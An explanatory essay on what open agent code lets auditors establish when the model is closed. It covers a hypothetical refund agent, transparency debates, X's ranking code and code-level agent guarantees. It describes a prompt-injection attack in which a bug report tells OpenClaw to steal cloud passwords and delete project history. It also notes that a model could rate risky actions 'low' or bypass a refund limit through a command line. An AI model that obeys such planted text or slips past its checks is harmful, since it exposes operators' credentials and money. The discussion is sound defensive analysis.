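# What Open Agent Code Tells an Auditor When the Model Behind It Is Closed

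## The parts of an AI agent and who can see them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. The program gives it tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare tax returns.

The program and the model often come from different companies. Many developers publish the program as open source, along with the standing instructions it sends to the model, and some operators (the businesses that run agents) publish logs of what their agents did. The model is usually closed, meaning that its maker does not publish the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds). Outsiders can reach it only through an API, an interface through which other programs send requests.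 The company that serves the model through the API is the provider. An auditor is anyone outside both the provider and the operator who has to judge what the agent does, such as a regulator, a hired assessor, a researcher or a customer. The auditor can read the program but cannot inspect the model, and so has to work out which conclusions the program alone supports.

Engineers call the program around the model a scaffold, a harness or orchestration code. The last name is the most descriptive, because the program builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits.

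### One request through the loop

A hypothetical shop uses an open-source agent to handle refund requests. The agent has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. Its code requires human approval for any single refund above $200. The shop publishes the agent's prompt (the standing instructions) and its logs, and rents a closed model through an API. This design is ordinary. *Agent harnesses*, a handbook from the software vendor Modular, lists among common uses a support agent that requests approval before a refund.

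A customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived cracked. The orchestration code assembles an input from the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message, and sends it to the provider. The provider's server converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the reply as either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.

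Here the model returns a call to the order look-up, with the order number filled in. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet because, as Modular puts it, "a request isn't an execution". The code first checks the call. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists the usual checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, and whether the action needs a person's approval. The look-up passes, so the code queries the database and finds that the machine cost $240 and arrived four days ago. It writes the call and the result to the log, adds both to the input and calls the model again.

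The second reply is a request to refund $240. The code compares 240 with 200, pauses, and sends the request to a member of staff. After she approves it, the code instructs the payment service and adds the result to the log and the input as before. The third reply is a request to send the customer an email, which the code sends. The fourth contains a closing message but no tool call, so the loop ends.

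This plain cycle is the main control structure in seven of the 13 open coding agents whose source code Rombaut (2026) read for *Inside the Scaffold*. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store anything for customers who forbid it. An operator whose agent works this way can therefore log everything its side sent to the model, which is very useful to an auditor.

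### The layers and who can see them

The provider's server also slightly changes what the operator sent before the model receives it. The table lists the layers of the refund agent, from the shop's code down to the provider's machines.

| Layer | Who can read it | Who can change it | Would the auditor see a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code, with the $200 rule | Anyone | The shop, and the open-source project whose updates it installs | Yes, in the version history, if the shop runs the code it publishes |
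| Prompt and settings, with the model's name | Anyone, as far as the shop publishes them | The shop | Yes, on the same condition |
| Systems behind the tools: order database, payment service, email | The shop and the companies that run them | The shop and those companies | Only through the results that reach the log |
| Logs | Anyone | The shop | New entries, yes; deleted or edited ones, not from the logs alone |
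| Provider's hidden instructions, filters and routing | The provider | The provider | Only if the provider announces it or the answers shift noticeably |
| Model weights | The provider | The provider | As above |
| Software, settings and hardware that run the model | The provider, and any cloud company whose machines it rents | The same companies | As above |

The serving configuration is everything on the provider's side that shapes an answer, from hidden instructions to hardware. A provider can change it without announcing the change or renaming the model, which is called a silent change.

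An auditor reads a public repository, but the shop runs a copy on its own computers, and the two can differ without anyone being dishonest. Codex, for example, comes with published instructions for each model, but it uses other instructions if a local settings file points to them. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own hardware, and its developers write that the same program serves one person's laptop or a whole team, with only the configuration differing. So the auditor of a particular agent needs that agent's settings as well as the project's code, and some evidence that the shop is running both. The shop can supply all of this, unlike the information that only the provider holds.

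An agent's code may not show an auditor everything its tools do. Codex restricts its built-in command tool's access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that these restrictions do not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. In the refund agent, the approval rule determines whether the agent sends an instruction to the payment service, but what the service does with it depends on a program the auditor may never have seen.

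Bolin describes how OpenAI's API handles a request from Codex. The request carries tool descriptions, instructions and a list of messages, which OpenAI's server arranges into the final prompt. Each message has a role that determines how much weight it should get, in the order system, developer, user, assistant. The server writes the system message, so the provider's own text ranks above even a complete published prompt. Bolin adds that another company's implementation could build the prompt differently, so an auditor cannot assume that a different provider adds less.

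The operator also cannot read some of what the API returns. Many models produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. In Bolin's example, the API returns a short summary of that text together with an encrypted block. The orchestration code stores the block and sends it back with the next call, but only OpenAI's server can decrypt it. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, Codex requests a shorter version from the server. This version includes another encrypted item, which preserves the model's understanding of the earlier exchange. From then on, the operator can log all the input it sends but cannot read that part of it.

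The shop knows little more about the model than its auditor does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes the same situation with HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. Those businesses cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use their agents. The index concludes that when control is spread over so many companies, no single one is clearly responsible. Even if the operator cooperates fully, an auditor still cannot inspect the provider's layers.

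### How common the arrangement is

Of the 30 agents in the index, 23 were fully closed at the end of 2025 and seven had published their orchestration code. Nearly all 30 relied on closed models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. At most seven agents therefore combined open code with a closed model, a minority of these best-known products. But the sample leans towards large companies and leaves out agents built for a single field. It would not include, for example, a refund agent that a shop assembled from open-source parts.

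Codex is the clearest case. In *Codex as a platform* (2026), Bonamy and Choi, two OpenAI employees, invite developers to inspect and adapt the orchestration code, and state that "model access and managed services remain separate". Their sample application resembles the refund agent. It handles delayed shipments and requires a person's approval before it rebooks one. Even on the operator's side, only some components are open. OpenAI's *Open Source* lists the command-line program and the server for embedding Codex in other products as open, and the web version and the extension for code editors as not open. An auditor who hears that a business "uses Codex" therefore has to ask which of these components it uses.

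OpenClaw's operator chooses whether to use a closed model. The program carries the permissive MIT licence, and its developers describe it as independent of any one model; it can run on a local model with no outside provider. OpenClaw's *FAQ* nevertheless recommends the strongest recent model available, especially for agents that have tools or read untrusted text, because weaker models are more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. In May 2026, all eight of the program's built-in model shortcuts pointed to Claude, GPT or Gemini models. If a provider returns certain errors, for instance because the operator has reached a usage limit, OpenClaw automatically tries the next model on the operator's list. An auditor can read that list in the settings, but needs a record of the run to know which model answered.

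Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent from 2025, was another of the seven. In its launch post, *Gemini CLI*, Google presented the open licence as a way for developers to understand the code and verify its security. On 18 June 2026, the program stopped working for people on free or personal paid plans, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google directed them to its Antigravity products, whose command-line agent is proprietary, as FOSS Force (2026) reported. OpenClaw users had faced a milder restriction in March, when Anthropic limited Pro and Max subscribers' use of Claude in open agent platforms, according to Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). Hugging Face serves open models and stood to gain from users leaving Claude. Both restrictions were public, so no auditor would have missed them, but they show that a model provider can stop an agent from working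 even when its code remains open to read.

### The questions an auditor brings

Auditors of the refund agent will not all want to know the same thing, and the layers they need differ accordingly.

The shop's insurer might ask whether any reply from the model could lead to a single refund of $500 without anyone's approval. The answer depends on the tools the code offers and the checks it makes before running them, so the insurer can look for it by reading the code, without testing the model.

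A consumer group is more likely to ask what the agent tends to do, such as how often it turns down honest claims or whether it treats customers who write poor English more harshly. The code allows the agent to grant or refuse a refund for the cracked coffee machine, and the outcome depends largely on the model. The group therefore has to run many test cases or study many logs, and its answer will be a rate with a margin of error. The provider's tests of the model alone are a poor substitute. Staufer and colleagues warn that such tests can give regulators and buyers false assurance, since an agent's risks depend on its tools and on how freely it acts. Yet tests of whole agents are scarce. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had their own system card (a developer's published account of a system's risks and tests), and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 of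 them.

Suppose a customer whose claim the agent refused goes to an ombudsman, who asks why the agent refused it. Rates across many runs can't explain a single refusal, so the ombudsman needs the record of that run, with the input, the tool results and the reply. The record may show that the look-up returned the wrong delivery date, which would explain the refusal. If every input was correct and the model still refused, the explanation lies somewhere in the provider's layers, and the ombudsman has at best a summary of the reasoning trace.

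Anyone who relies on an earlier audit needs to know whether the agent has changed since. Suppose an assessor tested it in March and the shop shows the certificate to a regulator in September. The public version history would show whether the shop had edited the prompt or installed an update in between, but not whether the provider had changed the serving configuration. A refusal rate measured in March is weak evidence about September if the model may have changed, whereas the approval rule for refunds above $200 still applies as long as the shop runs the same code.

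## What it means to call such a system transparent

"Transparent" can mean that a system's materials are published or that people can find out why it made a decision. The shop publishes its agent's code, prompt and logs, so it could reasonably advertise the agent as transparent in the first sense. A customer who cannot find out why the agent refused their claim might think that absurd, because they have the second sense in mind.

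### Five meanings of the word

When the shop calls the system transparent, it means that it has put the material where anyone can get it. Inspection also requires someone who can read the material and find what matters in it, which publication doesn't guarantee. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* recounts how Heartbleed, a security flaw in the open-source program OpenSSL, went unnoticed in the public code from 2011 until 2014, even though hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on OpenSSL and thousands of computer scientists worked with its code regularly.

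The customer wants an explanation of one output, the refusal to pay for her cracked coffee machine, and a complete copy of the code may not provide it. She might also want to verify a claim, such as the shop's assurance that its agent uses the published prompt. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that even when a rule is fully disclosed, people can still wonder whether it decided their own case.

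Accountability requires someone who can demand answers and act on them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, conclude that algorithmic accountability depends on a critical audience. If no regulator, journalist or customer reads the shop's logs, publishing them puts little pressure on the shop. Even if the shop published no code, a court could still hold it to account by appointing an expert to examine the agent in private and ordering the shop to pay.

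People who build agents also differ over what "transparency" means. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of one large technology organisation, each of whom had built a tool in which several language-model agents work together. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had non-technical ones, such as product management. The researchers scheduled an hour with each person to ask about the systems they had built, how they used them and what they understood by transparency. They then labelled the recurring ideas in nine hours of transcripts with 89 codes and grouped the codes into themes.

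One participant wanted open models, open code and a package that would let others reproduce the results. Another wanted products to include a statement of what they cannot do. A third thought it was too early to design transparency for users, and wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could fix bugs. Participants in compliance-heavy work wanted to trace an answer back to the data and steps behind it. The catch-22 in the paper's title came from a participant who thought businesses need transparency before they can rely on agents in the long run, but don't ask for it until someone convinces them that the agents work.

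Naik and colleagues interviewed only thirteen people from one company, so they cannot show how common each view is, and they recorded opinions without measuring how transparent the systems were. The interviews do show how easily an auditor and a developer could misunderstand each other. A developer who can trace every message between agents may sincerely call the system transparent, although the trace doesn't show what happens inside the model. The participant who wanted reproducible results imagined telling users to "just insert your API key here". If the model is closed, that key gives users access to whatever version the provider is serving that day, which may not reproduce the original results.

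### Three ways a model can be opaque

A model can be opaque because outsiders have no access to it. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this legal opacity, since companies maintain it through trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. It doesn't depend on complexity, so even a decision tree simple enough to follow on paper is a black box to outsiders if it is kept secret. The provider could end this kind of opacity just by granting access.

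A model can also be opaque because it changes. Kroll and colleagues warn that when a system keeps changing, the rule its operator disclosed may be obsolete before anyone has analysed it. Access on one day does not solve this problem, so the provider would have to keep the model unchanged, or keep dated copies and record which one answered each request.

Finally, it may be that nobody can interpret the model, even with access to its weights. Söderlund calls this technical opacity and notes that even a system's own developers may be unable to overcome it. Anyone with the weights can calculate what the model does with the customer's message, but the calculation consists of billions of small arithmetic steps, and no single step corresponds to a reason such as "the photo did not show a crack". Researchers can identify some of what happens inside such a calculation, but using that to explain a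 particular refusal is a scientific problem that no disclosure rule will solve.

The shop's closed model is opaque in all three ways.

### The argument against partial openness

A sceptic about open agent code could argue as follows:

1. An audit must tell what a system will do.
2. What an agent does depends on its model.
3. The auditor can neither inspect the model nor hold it fixed.
4. So open code does not make the agent transparent.

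Premise 2 is hard to deny, since the shop's code leaves the claim about the coffee machine to the model. Kroll and colleagues made a similar point about machine learning in general, that source code shows how a system learned but not the rule it learned from the data. The shop's code reveals even less, because it contains only instructions for calling a model that another company trained.

Premise 3 covers access and fixity but not interpretation. Premise 1 is the weakest of the three. No audit predicts every action, so the premise has to mean something less demanding, perhaps that an audit should establish limits or rates. The conclusion is also vague unless we specify which kind of transparency it means, since open code does provide one kind, publication.

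One objection is that many audit questions, such as the insurer's question about a $500 refund, concern only what the agent is permitted to do. The insurer wants what programmers call an invariant, which Kroll and colleagues define as a fact about a program's behaviour that holds whatever its internal state or input. The model's reply is just another input to the orchestration code, so an auditor can establish some invariants without knowing anything about the model.

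That is enough to show that premise 1 is false as a general statement about audits. But it does not help the consumer group, because the shop's code permits the agent to refuse every honest claim, and a limit on payments would never reveal such refusals. The sceptic's argument still holds for questions about tendencies and reasons.

### The same agent with an open-weight model

Another objection is that open weights would not explain the refusal either, so the sceptic is blaming secrecy for a problem that all large models share. To test this, suppose the shop replaces its closed model with one whose weights are published, runs the new model on its own computers, and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

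The auditor can now keep a copy of the weights and check in September that the shop is using the same file as in March. She can also take the logged input from the coffee machine claim, correct the customer's spelling, run the model again and see whether it still refuses. (Whether two runs on identical input give identical text depends on the software and hardware.) The consumer group could do the same with thousands of claims and know that the model had not changed halfway through. Researchers could study the model's internal activity to find out, for instance, whether it represents a customer's nationality when it decides.

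The auditor still lacks the model's reason for refusing the claim. If the refusal disappears when the spelling improves, she has found a cause, and some people would call that an explanation. But she found it by experiment, and she could have run the same experiment on the closed model, though with less confidence that she was testing the model that had refused the claim.

The objection is right about explanation, but closed weights still make a difference. Without access to the weights, the auditor can't confirm that the model has stayed the same, re-run the same version or study its internals, and that is enough to support premise 3. The benefits of open weights also depend on where the model runs. If the shop rents the open-weight model from a hosting company, the auditor can study the published weights but has to trust that the host serves them unaltered.

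### Auditing people without reading their minds

Auditors can review a claims clerk's decisions without inspecting her brain. They check that she had the authority to decide, followed the procedure and kept records, and they may ask a colleague to review a sample of her cases. The Niskanen Center's *Whither algorithmic accountability?* quotes the investor Vijay Pande as saying that human intelligence has always been a black box. On this view, it is unfair to demand access to a model's workings when an agent with published code and logs may leave better records than the clerk did.

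Kroll and colleagues reply that lawmakers and courts developed their oversight tools for human decision makers, and that these tools often fail with computers. A court can ask what the clerk intended, but it is unclear how it would judge the intent of software. The clerk can also be questioned months later, and the shop's staff records will show if she has been replaced, whereas a provider can replace a model and keep the same name.

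Another problem, Kroll and colleagues note, is that when a decision involves chance, someone can rerun the program until it gives the desired result, and a computer can make thousands of attempts in minutes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a dishonest shop could put the coffee machine claim to the model ten times and publish only the log of the run that ended in a refusal. If a manager made a clerk decide the same claim ten times, the clerk would at least be a witness to the repeated attempts.

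Procedures and records can still be useful for auditing agents, but somebody has to design them so that an outsider can check them. This was the main proposal of *Accountable Algorithms*.

### The older debate about source code

Kroll and colleagues argued in 2016 that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated decision process is fair. Legal scholars had by then been calling for more transparency in automated decisions for twenty years, and publishing the code was the most obvious way to provide it.

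Disclosing a system's code is often not enough, because reading and testing a program may not establish what the auditor wants to know unless its designers planned for such checks. For example, an auditor who reads a lottery program cannot tell whether the organiser ran it only once. Systems also change after their code is disclosed. Some secrecy is also legitimate, since tax cheats would avoid the signs of fraud a tax authority looks for if it published them.

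Source code is often unnecessary because cryptography offers other kinds of proof. An organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a sealed fingerprint of its rule, and later show that it has not changed the rule. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a decision followed from the rule without revealing the rule. The aim is what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation applies the same announced rules to everyone. The organisation must fix the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, make each decision reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and prevent anyone with an interest in the result from controlling random choices. Their worked example is the US State Department's diversity visa lottery.

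The shop could meet this standard for its $200 approval rule but not for the refusal, because it has no copy of the model to commit to. The provider has a copy and could in principle publish a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them. Secrecy therefore does not in itself rule out accountability, but without such a commitment the auditor can only take the provider's word. Procedural regularity is also a modest goal, since a shop that consistently applied an unfair refund policy would satisfy it.

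In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) reject the assumption that seeing inside a system means understanding it or being able to govern it, and list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. It can overwhelm readers, sometimes deliberately, and leaves individuals to interpret what they see. Even complete disclosure of an algorithm and its data shows the system at only one moment.

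Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how its technical and human parts work together, rather than inside any one component. In the refund agent, the human parts would include the employee who approves large refunds. If she clicks "approve" within two seconds every time, the $200 rule provides no protection, and an auditor who read only the code wouldn't find that out. This advice usefully widens an audit but doesn't tell the auditor how much evidence is enough.

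Qualified transparency is a more practical compromise, in which a trusted expert body gets full access to inspect and test a system but must by law keep what it learns confidential. Söderlund, who traces the idea to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, argues that the EU's AI Act in effect adopts it by giving oversight bodies access to confidential information. To work well, such a body needs technical and legal expertise, impartiality and the power to enforce its findings.

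In the refund agent's case, this body could read the provider's hidden instructions without exposing them to competitors. It could also detect silent changes if it returned regularly or had access to the provider's records of them. It could not interpret the model any better than anyone else, and Söderlund counts technical opacity among the problems that remain. The customer would also have to trust the body's report, since she could not see the evidence.

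### The precedent of Twitter and X

The closest precedent for an open program around a closed model is Twitter, now called X, which has published parts of the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds, beginning on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examines the first release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Twitter published the code for training its ranking models but withheld the models and the data, whose release would have violated users' privacy. It also withheld the code for training detectors of most kinds of rule-breaking posts, so that people could not use the code to evade detection.

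Analysts learned from Twitter's code that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. They could not tell from this how many more people saw those tweets, because reach also depends on how users respond. Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the formula that weighs likes, replies and other reactions against each other, which was not in the code. Twitter adjusted the weights often, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them in a separate file. It had already changed that file once by the time Narayanan wrote. Nobody could use the release to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person.

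Researchers might have filled some of these gaps by testing the live system from outside. But *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that Twitter had recently raised the price of its data interface to $500,000 a year, which put the necessary data out of reach for most researchers.

In 2025, X updated the code and added Grok, a proprietary language model, to help moderate, label and rank posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined this version, which has about 615,000 lines. Such work is rare. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly. They traced each decision in the finished feed back through the code to whatever produced it, excluding code that the running system never reaches. They found 13 dead ends, places where the running code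 depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. Another 36 references, left over from 2023, would also have looked like dead ends if they had not excluded the unused code.

Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes, which fit the refund agent well.

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example from X | Counterpart in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score from 0 to 100 | The approval rule with its $200 limit |
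| II | The logic, but not the values in use | A factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow; the published default is 0.75, but X may override it | The same rule, if the shop kept the limit in a private settings file |
| III | Only the call to the component | The step that attaches Grok's labels to a post | The call to the closed model |
| IV | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts | A list of suspected fraudsters that the code mentions and the shop keeps private |

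The components that filter and rank posts fell into the two least inspectable classes, and the arrival of Grok made them harder to inspect. An auditor could see that X used Grok to make a judgement and which labels it returned, but not the prompts or weights behind them. The refund agent's auditor can tell even less about the provider's hidden instructions, since they are not even named in the shop's code.

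X published a new system in 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in January to release all the recommendation code within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) described a program it calls the orchestration layer, built around a Grok-based ranking model named Phoenix. X had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, so the code decided less than before and relied mostly on the model. The release included a pre-trained "mini" Phoenix with two layers, which made it easier for outsiders to run the whole process, but the scoring formula showed the weights only as symbols.

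On 13 August, X added the working weights and the code that filters posts. In the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) judged this release far more substantial than the earlier ones. The report's headline finding was that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. In Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, publishing such values moves a component from class II to class I. According to Pensler (2026), in *Auf GitHub*, X also began to let users who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing how the ranking system had affected their posts and account.

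Verification lagged behind publication. In July, Musk promised to open X's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026). By 25 July, X had not named an auditor or described a procedure (IT之家, *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”*, 2026). Pensler mentions that unnamed scientists saw the ranking code before the August release, but reading the code would not show whether it matched what the servers run.

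X could at least arrange that comparison itself, because it controls both the program and the servers, but the shop would need its provider's consent.

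## What the code and prompts establish whatever the model does

The insurer wants to know whether any reply from the model could lead to a $500 refund that nobody approved. That question has an exact form. Let H be the orchestration code together with its settings. A run of the agent depends on H, on the sequence m of outputs that the model returns, and on everything else that reaches the program, e, such as customers' messages, tool results and staff decisions. A property P follows from H alone if

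for every possible m and every possible e, the run of H on m and e satisfies P.

Such a property is a code guarantee, an invariant in Kroll and colleagues' sense. The definition does not refer to any particular model, so P still holds if the provider changes the model without notice, or even if its server starts returning random text.

A tendency depends on the model. For example, "the agent refuses 4% of honest claims" gives the probability of an outcome for a particular model and mix of customers.

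"Every possible m" includes broken outputs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pi, an open-source coding agent, discards every tool call in a reply that the provider cut off at its length limit. A program can often repair the broken end of such a reply and extract a tool call that looks valid, but a request to refund $190 could then become a request to refund $19.

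An assessor can refute a guarantee with one sequence of outputs that breaks P, without showing that the model would ever produce it. The worst case is the right one to consider for a limit on losses, even though a developer might find this unreasonably strict because no decent model would request fifty refunds in a row. Outsiders can influence the model's outputs by hiding instructions in text it reads, and the provider can replace the model without notice.

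### The refund limit in detail

To confirm that the code guarantees the $200 rule, the insurer's assessor looks for every place where the code can instruct the payment service and checks that the comparison with 200 comes first. She also checks that the code compares the same amount it later sends, and that it rejects negative numbers and other currencies. If all of this holds, no single refund above $200 leaves the program without approval.

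The rule covers only single refunds. Four refunds of $190 pass it and cost the shop $760. Without anyone's approval, n refunds can cost up to $200 × n, so the total depends on how long the loop can run. Barbaste and colleagues report that Gemini CLI stops a session after 100 turns by default. With the same limit and at most one refund per turn, a refund agent could pay out up to $20,000 in one conversation. Pi and OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, set no limit by default.

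A limit on the total needs its own code. Let S be the amount already refunded on an order and r the new request. The code could refuse the request if S + r exceeds the price of the order, and ask for approval if S + r exceeds $200. It has to keep S in a database, because if the total started from zero in each conversation, a customer could avoid the limit by opening another one. The code must also read and update S in a single step. Several of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied can run all the tool calls in one reply at the same time, so four refund calls could otherwise each read S = 0 before any of the others had updated it.

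Code can also guarantee that something happens, which is more useful to the consumer group. The program can detect whether a run ended in a refund, because it would have sent the instruction itself. It could put every claim that ended without one in a queue for a member of staff, whatever the model wrote to the customer. The model might still refuse honest claims, but staff could overturn those refusals. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a comparable check. If the model tries to finish after changing code files without testing them, the program makes it continue.

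### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Suppose the shop adds "Never refund the same order twice" to its prompt. The program does nothing with this sentence except send it to the model. The model can still output a second refund call, and if it does, the code will carry it out. The sentence probably makes second refunds rarer, but only experiments can show by how much.

An auditor can easily mistake a prompt's description of a check for evidence that the code performs it. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, the tool will return an error if the model tries to edit a file it has not read. Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code that keeps track of which files the model has read, and found none. They call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". An auditor can use the same method on the refund agent by listing every "never" and "always" in the prompt, then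 looking for the code that enforces each one.

Some rules run in code but depend on a model's answer. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, can have the model rate the risk of its own actions and require confirmation for those rated risky. The model can rate any action "low", so this check alone does not guarantee that a risky action will need confirmation. OpenHands can also combine the model's rating with fixed rules that recognise certain dangerous commands, such as one to delete everything, and use whichever rating is higher. The model then cannot lower a rating set by the fixed rules, so the commands they flag as risky will always need confirmation.

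Codex has a reviewer called Guardian, a separate model session that assesses commands requiring approval. The code guarantees that a command is blocked if Guardian's verdict is late or malformed, but whether Guardian recognises a harmful command depends on the model's tendencies. If a shop let such a reviewer decide in place of its staff, the $200 rule would become a tendency too, even though the number in the code stayed the same.

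### From narrow tools to a command line

An auditor can easily work out the limits of what the refund agent can do because each of its tools does only one thing. The table adds two tools with broader uses that the shop might be tempted to install.

| Tool | What the model's output specifies | What the code can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | An order number | The tool reads orders and changes nothing | Whose order it reads, unless the code checks |
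| Refund | An order number and an amount | No single refund above $200 without approval | Whether the customer deserved it |
| Email | The text | The message goes only to the address on the order | Anything the text promises |
| Browser | Any page, click or form entry | Which sites it can reach, if the program limits them | Whatever the logged-in account can do there |
| Command line | Any command | Little beyond the limits of the sandbox | Whatever the files, network and passwords within reach allow |

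Suppose the shop adds the command line, on a machine that stores the key to its payment service. The $200 rule is still in the refund tool, unchanged since the insurer's assessor found it. But the model can now return a command that uses the key to contact the payment service directly, bypassing the refund tool, so the rule no longer guarantees anything about the refunds the shop makes.

The number of tools or lines of code doesn't show what an agent can do. Rombaut found that 13 coding agents had between 0 and 37 tools each, but mini-SWE-agent can read, search, edit and run code with only one, a command line. Its core is about 100 lines long, and an auditor could read it in an hour. She would learn that the agent stops at set limits on steps and cost, but almost nothing about what it might do before then. AutoCodeRover gives its model eight tools in the search phase, but they only search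 and read, so the model can't change a file in that phase whatever it returns.

Some developers try to filter commands. Hermes undoes common tricks for disguising commands, then matches each one against 47 dangerous patterns. The code can guarantee that a matching command won't run without passing a further check, but no list of patterns covers every way to delete a file. OpenCode parses each command to work out which permission it needs, which makes approvals more precise but has the same limitation.

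*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, describes a possible attack. A developer lets OpenClaw work on a project and asks it to summarise recent bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud passwords, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. OpenClaw runs with the developer's own permissions, so every step is an ordinary action, and the log records a series of legitimate tool calls.

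Chen and colleagues conclude that for agents with open-ended tasks and tools, neither code analysis nor any finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour. This seems right about behaviour in general, but it still allows guarantees about what an agent can access, and they also recommend limiting an agent's authority. If the agent had been unable to access the password file, no bug report could have made it send the file.

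A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around whatever the model runs. Codex, for example, restricts its command tool this way, and on Linux it can make everything outside chosen folders read-only. Five of the eleven systems in *Harness Engineering* have no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers deliberately left one out because they thought a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

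Credentials (passwords and keys) set the other limit. Omnigent, a program from Databricks that coordinates other companies' agents, can keep the real keys outside the sandbox. The agent works with placeholders, and a separate program swaps in the keys as a request leaves. This hides the key but does not limit its use. To block large refunds, the shop would also need that program to refuse them, or a key with a refund cap set by the payment service. If the shop relied on the cap, the auditor would have to examine it as well as the shop's code.

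All of this assumes that H stays the same during the run. An agent that can edit its own settings can remove its limits, so Codex keeps its settings folder read-only even inside a folder the agent can write to. Hermes has a setting that skips most approvals, but reads it only at startup so that malicious instructions cannot turn it on later.

### Two studies of agents' source code

Most of these details come from two studies published in 2026, whose methods show how much careful reading can establish. Rombaut chose 13 of 22 candidate agents, requiring each to be built for programming, have readable source code and differ in design from the others. For each agent, Rombaut worked from one fixed version, traced the main loop from call to call and filled in a standard template, citing a file and line number for every claim. Language models helped to navigate the code. Rombaut later checked 296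 claims, confirming 267, correcting 19, mostly for shifted line numbers, and accepting 10 as minor simplifications. This is a good record, though Rombaut did both the reading and the checking.

Eleven of the 13 agents combine several control patterns, such as a plain loop with a cycle of testing and repair, so a general label like "tool-using agent" reveals little about any of them. Reading the code also revealed facts that a log would have obscured. In one mode of Agentless, the editing tool always returns a message that the file has been edited successfully, whatever the model requested, and the program applies the edits only afterwards. Rombaut cautions that source code shows what an agent can do, but not which optional features people use.

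Barbaste and colleagues read about four million lines of Python, TypeScript and Rust from eleven systems, including the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral and seven open-source projects. They compared the systems part by part, from the main loop to safety controls. All but two of the versions they used were from July 2026. For eight systems, they also had copies from April and could see what had changed.

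The researchers found three things missing from all eleven agents. One is a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, a ready-made library for building agents. They expected at least one agent to use such a framework and spent several weeks looking for counterexamples. An auditor can therefore find the main loop in each project's own code, but what she learns from one project won't fully carry over to the next.

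They search source code using keywords, file names and the structure of the code. None of them searches it by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Keyword search makes it easier to check what the model was shown, because repeating a search on the same files gives the same results.

None of the eleven prompts contains an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They include warnings against operational accidents, such as destroying a project's history, but leave misuse to the model's training and the provider's filters. An auditor will therefore find almost nothing in the repository about whether such an agent would help with a crime, since that depends on how the model tends to behave.

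The first two absences do not hold for every agent. In Rombaut's sample, Prometheus runs on LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, and Moatless Tools searches code by embeddings. Both are research agents with small followings, whereas Barbaste and colleagues mostly chose popular products. A shop that builds a refund agent from open-source parts could well use a framework, and the agent's auditor would then have to read the framework's code too.

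The studies also differ on Gemini CLI. Rombaut lists it among the agents that run commands with no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe its sandboxes for three operating systems. Rombaut may have recorded the default, and Barbaste and colleagues the available options.

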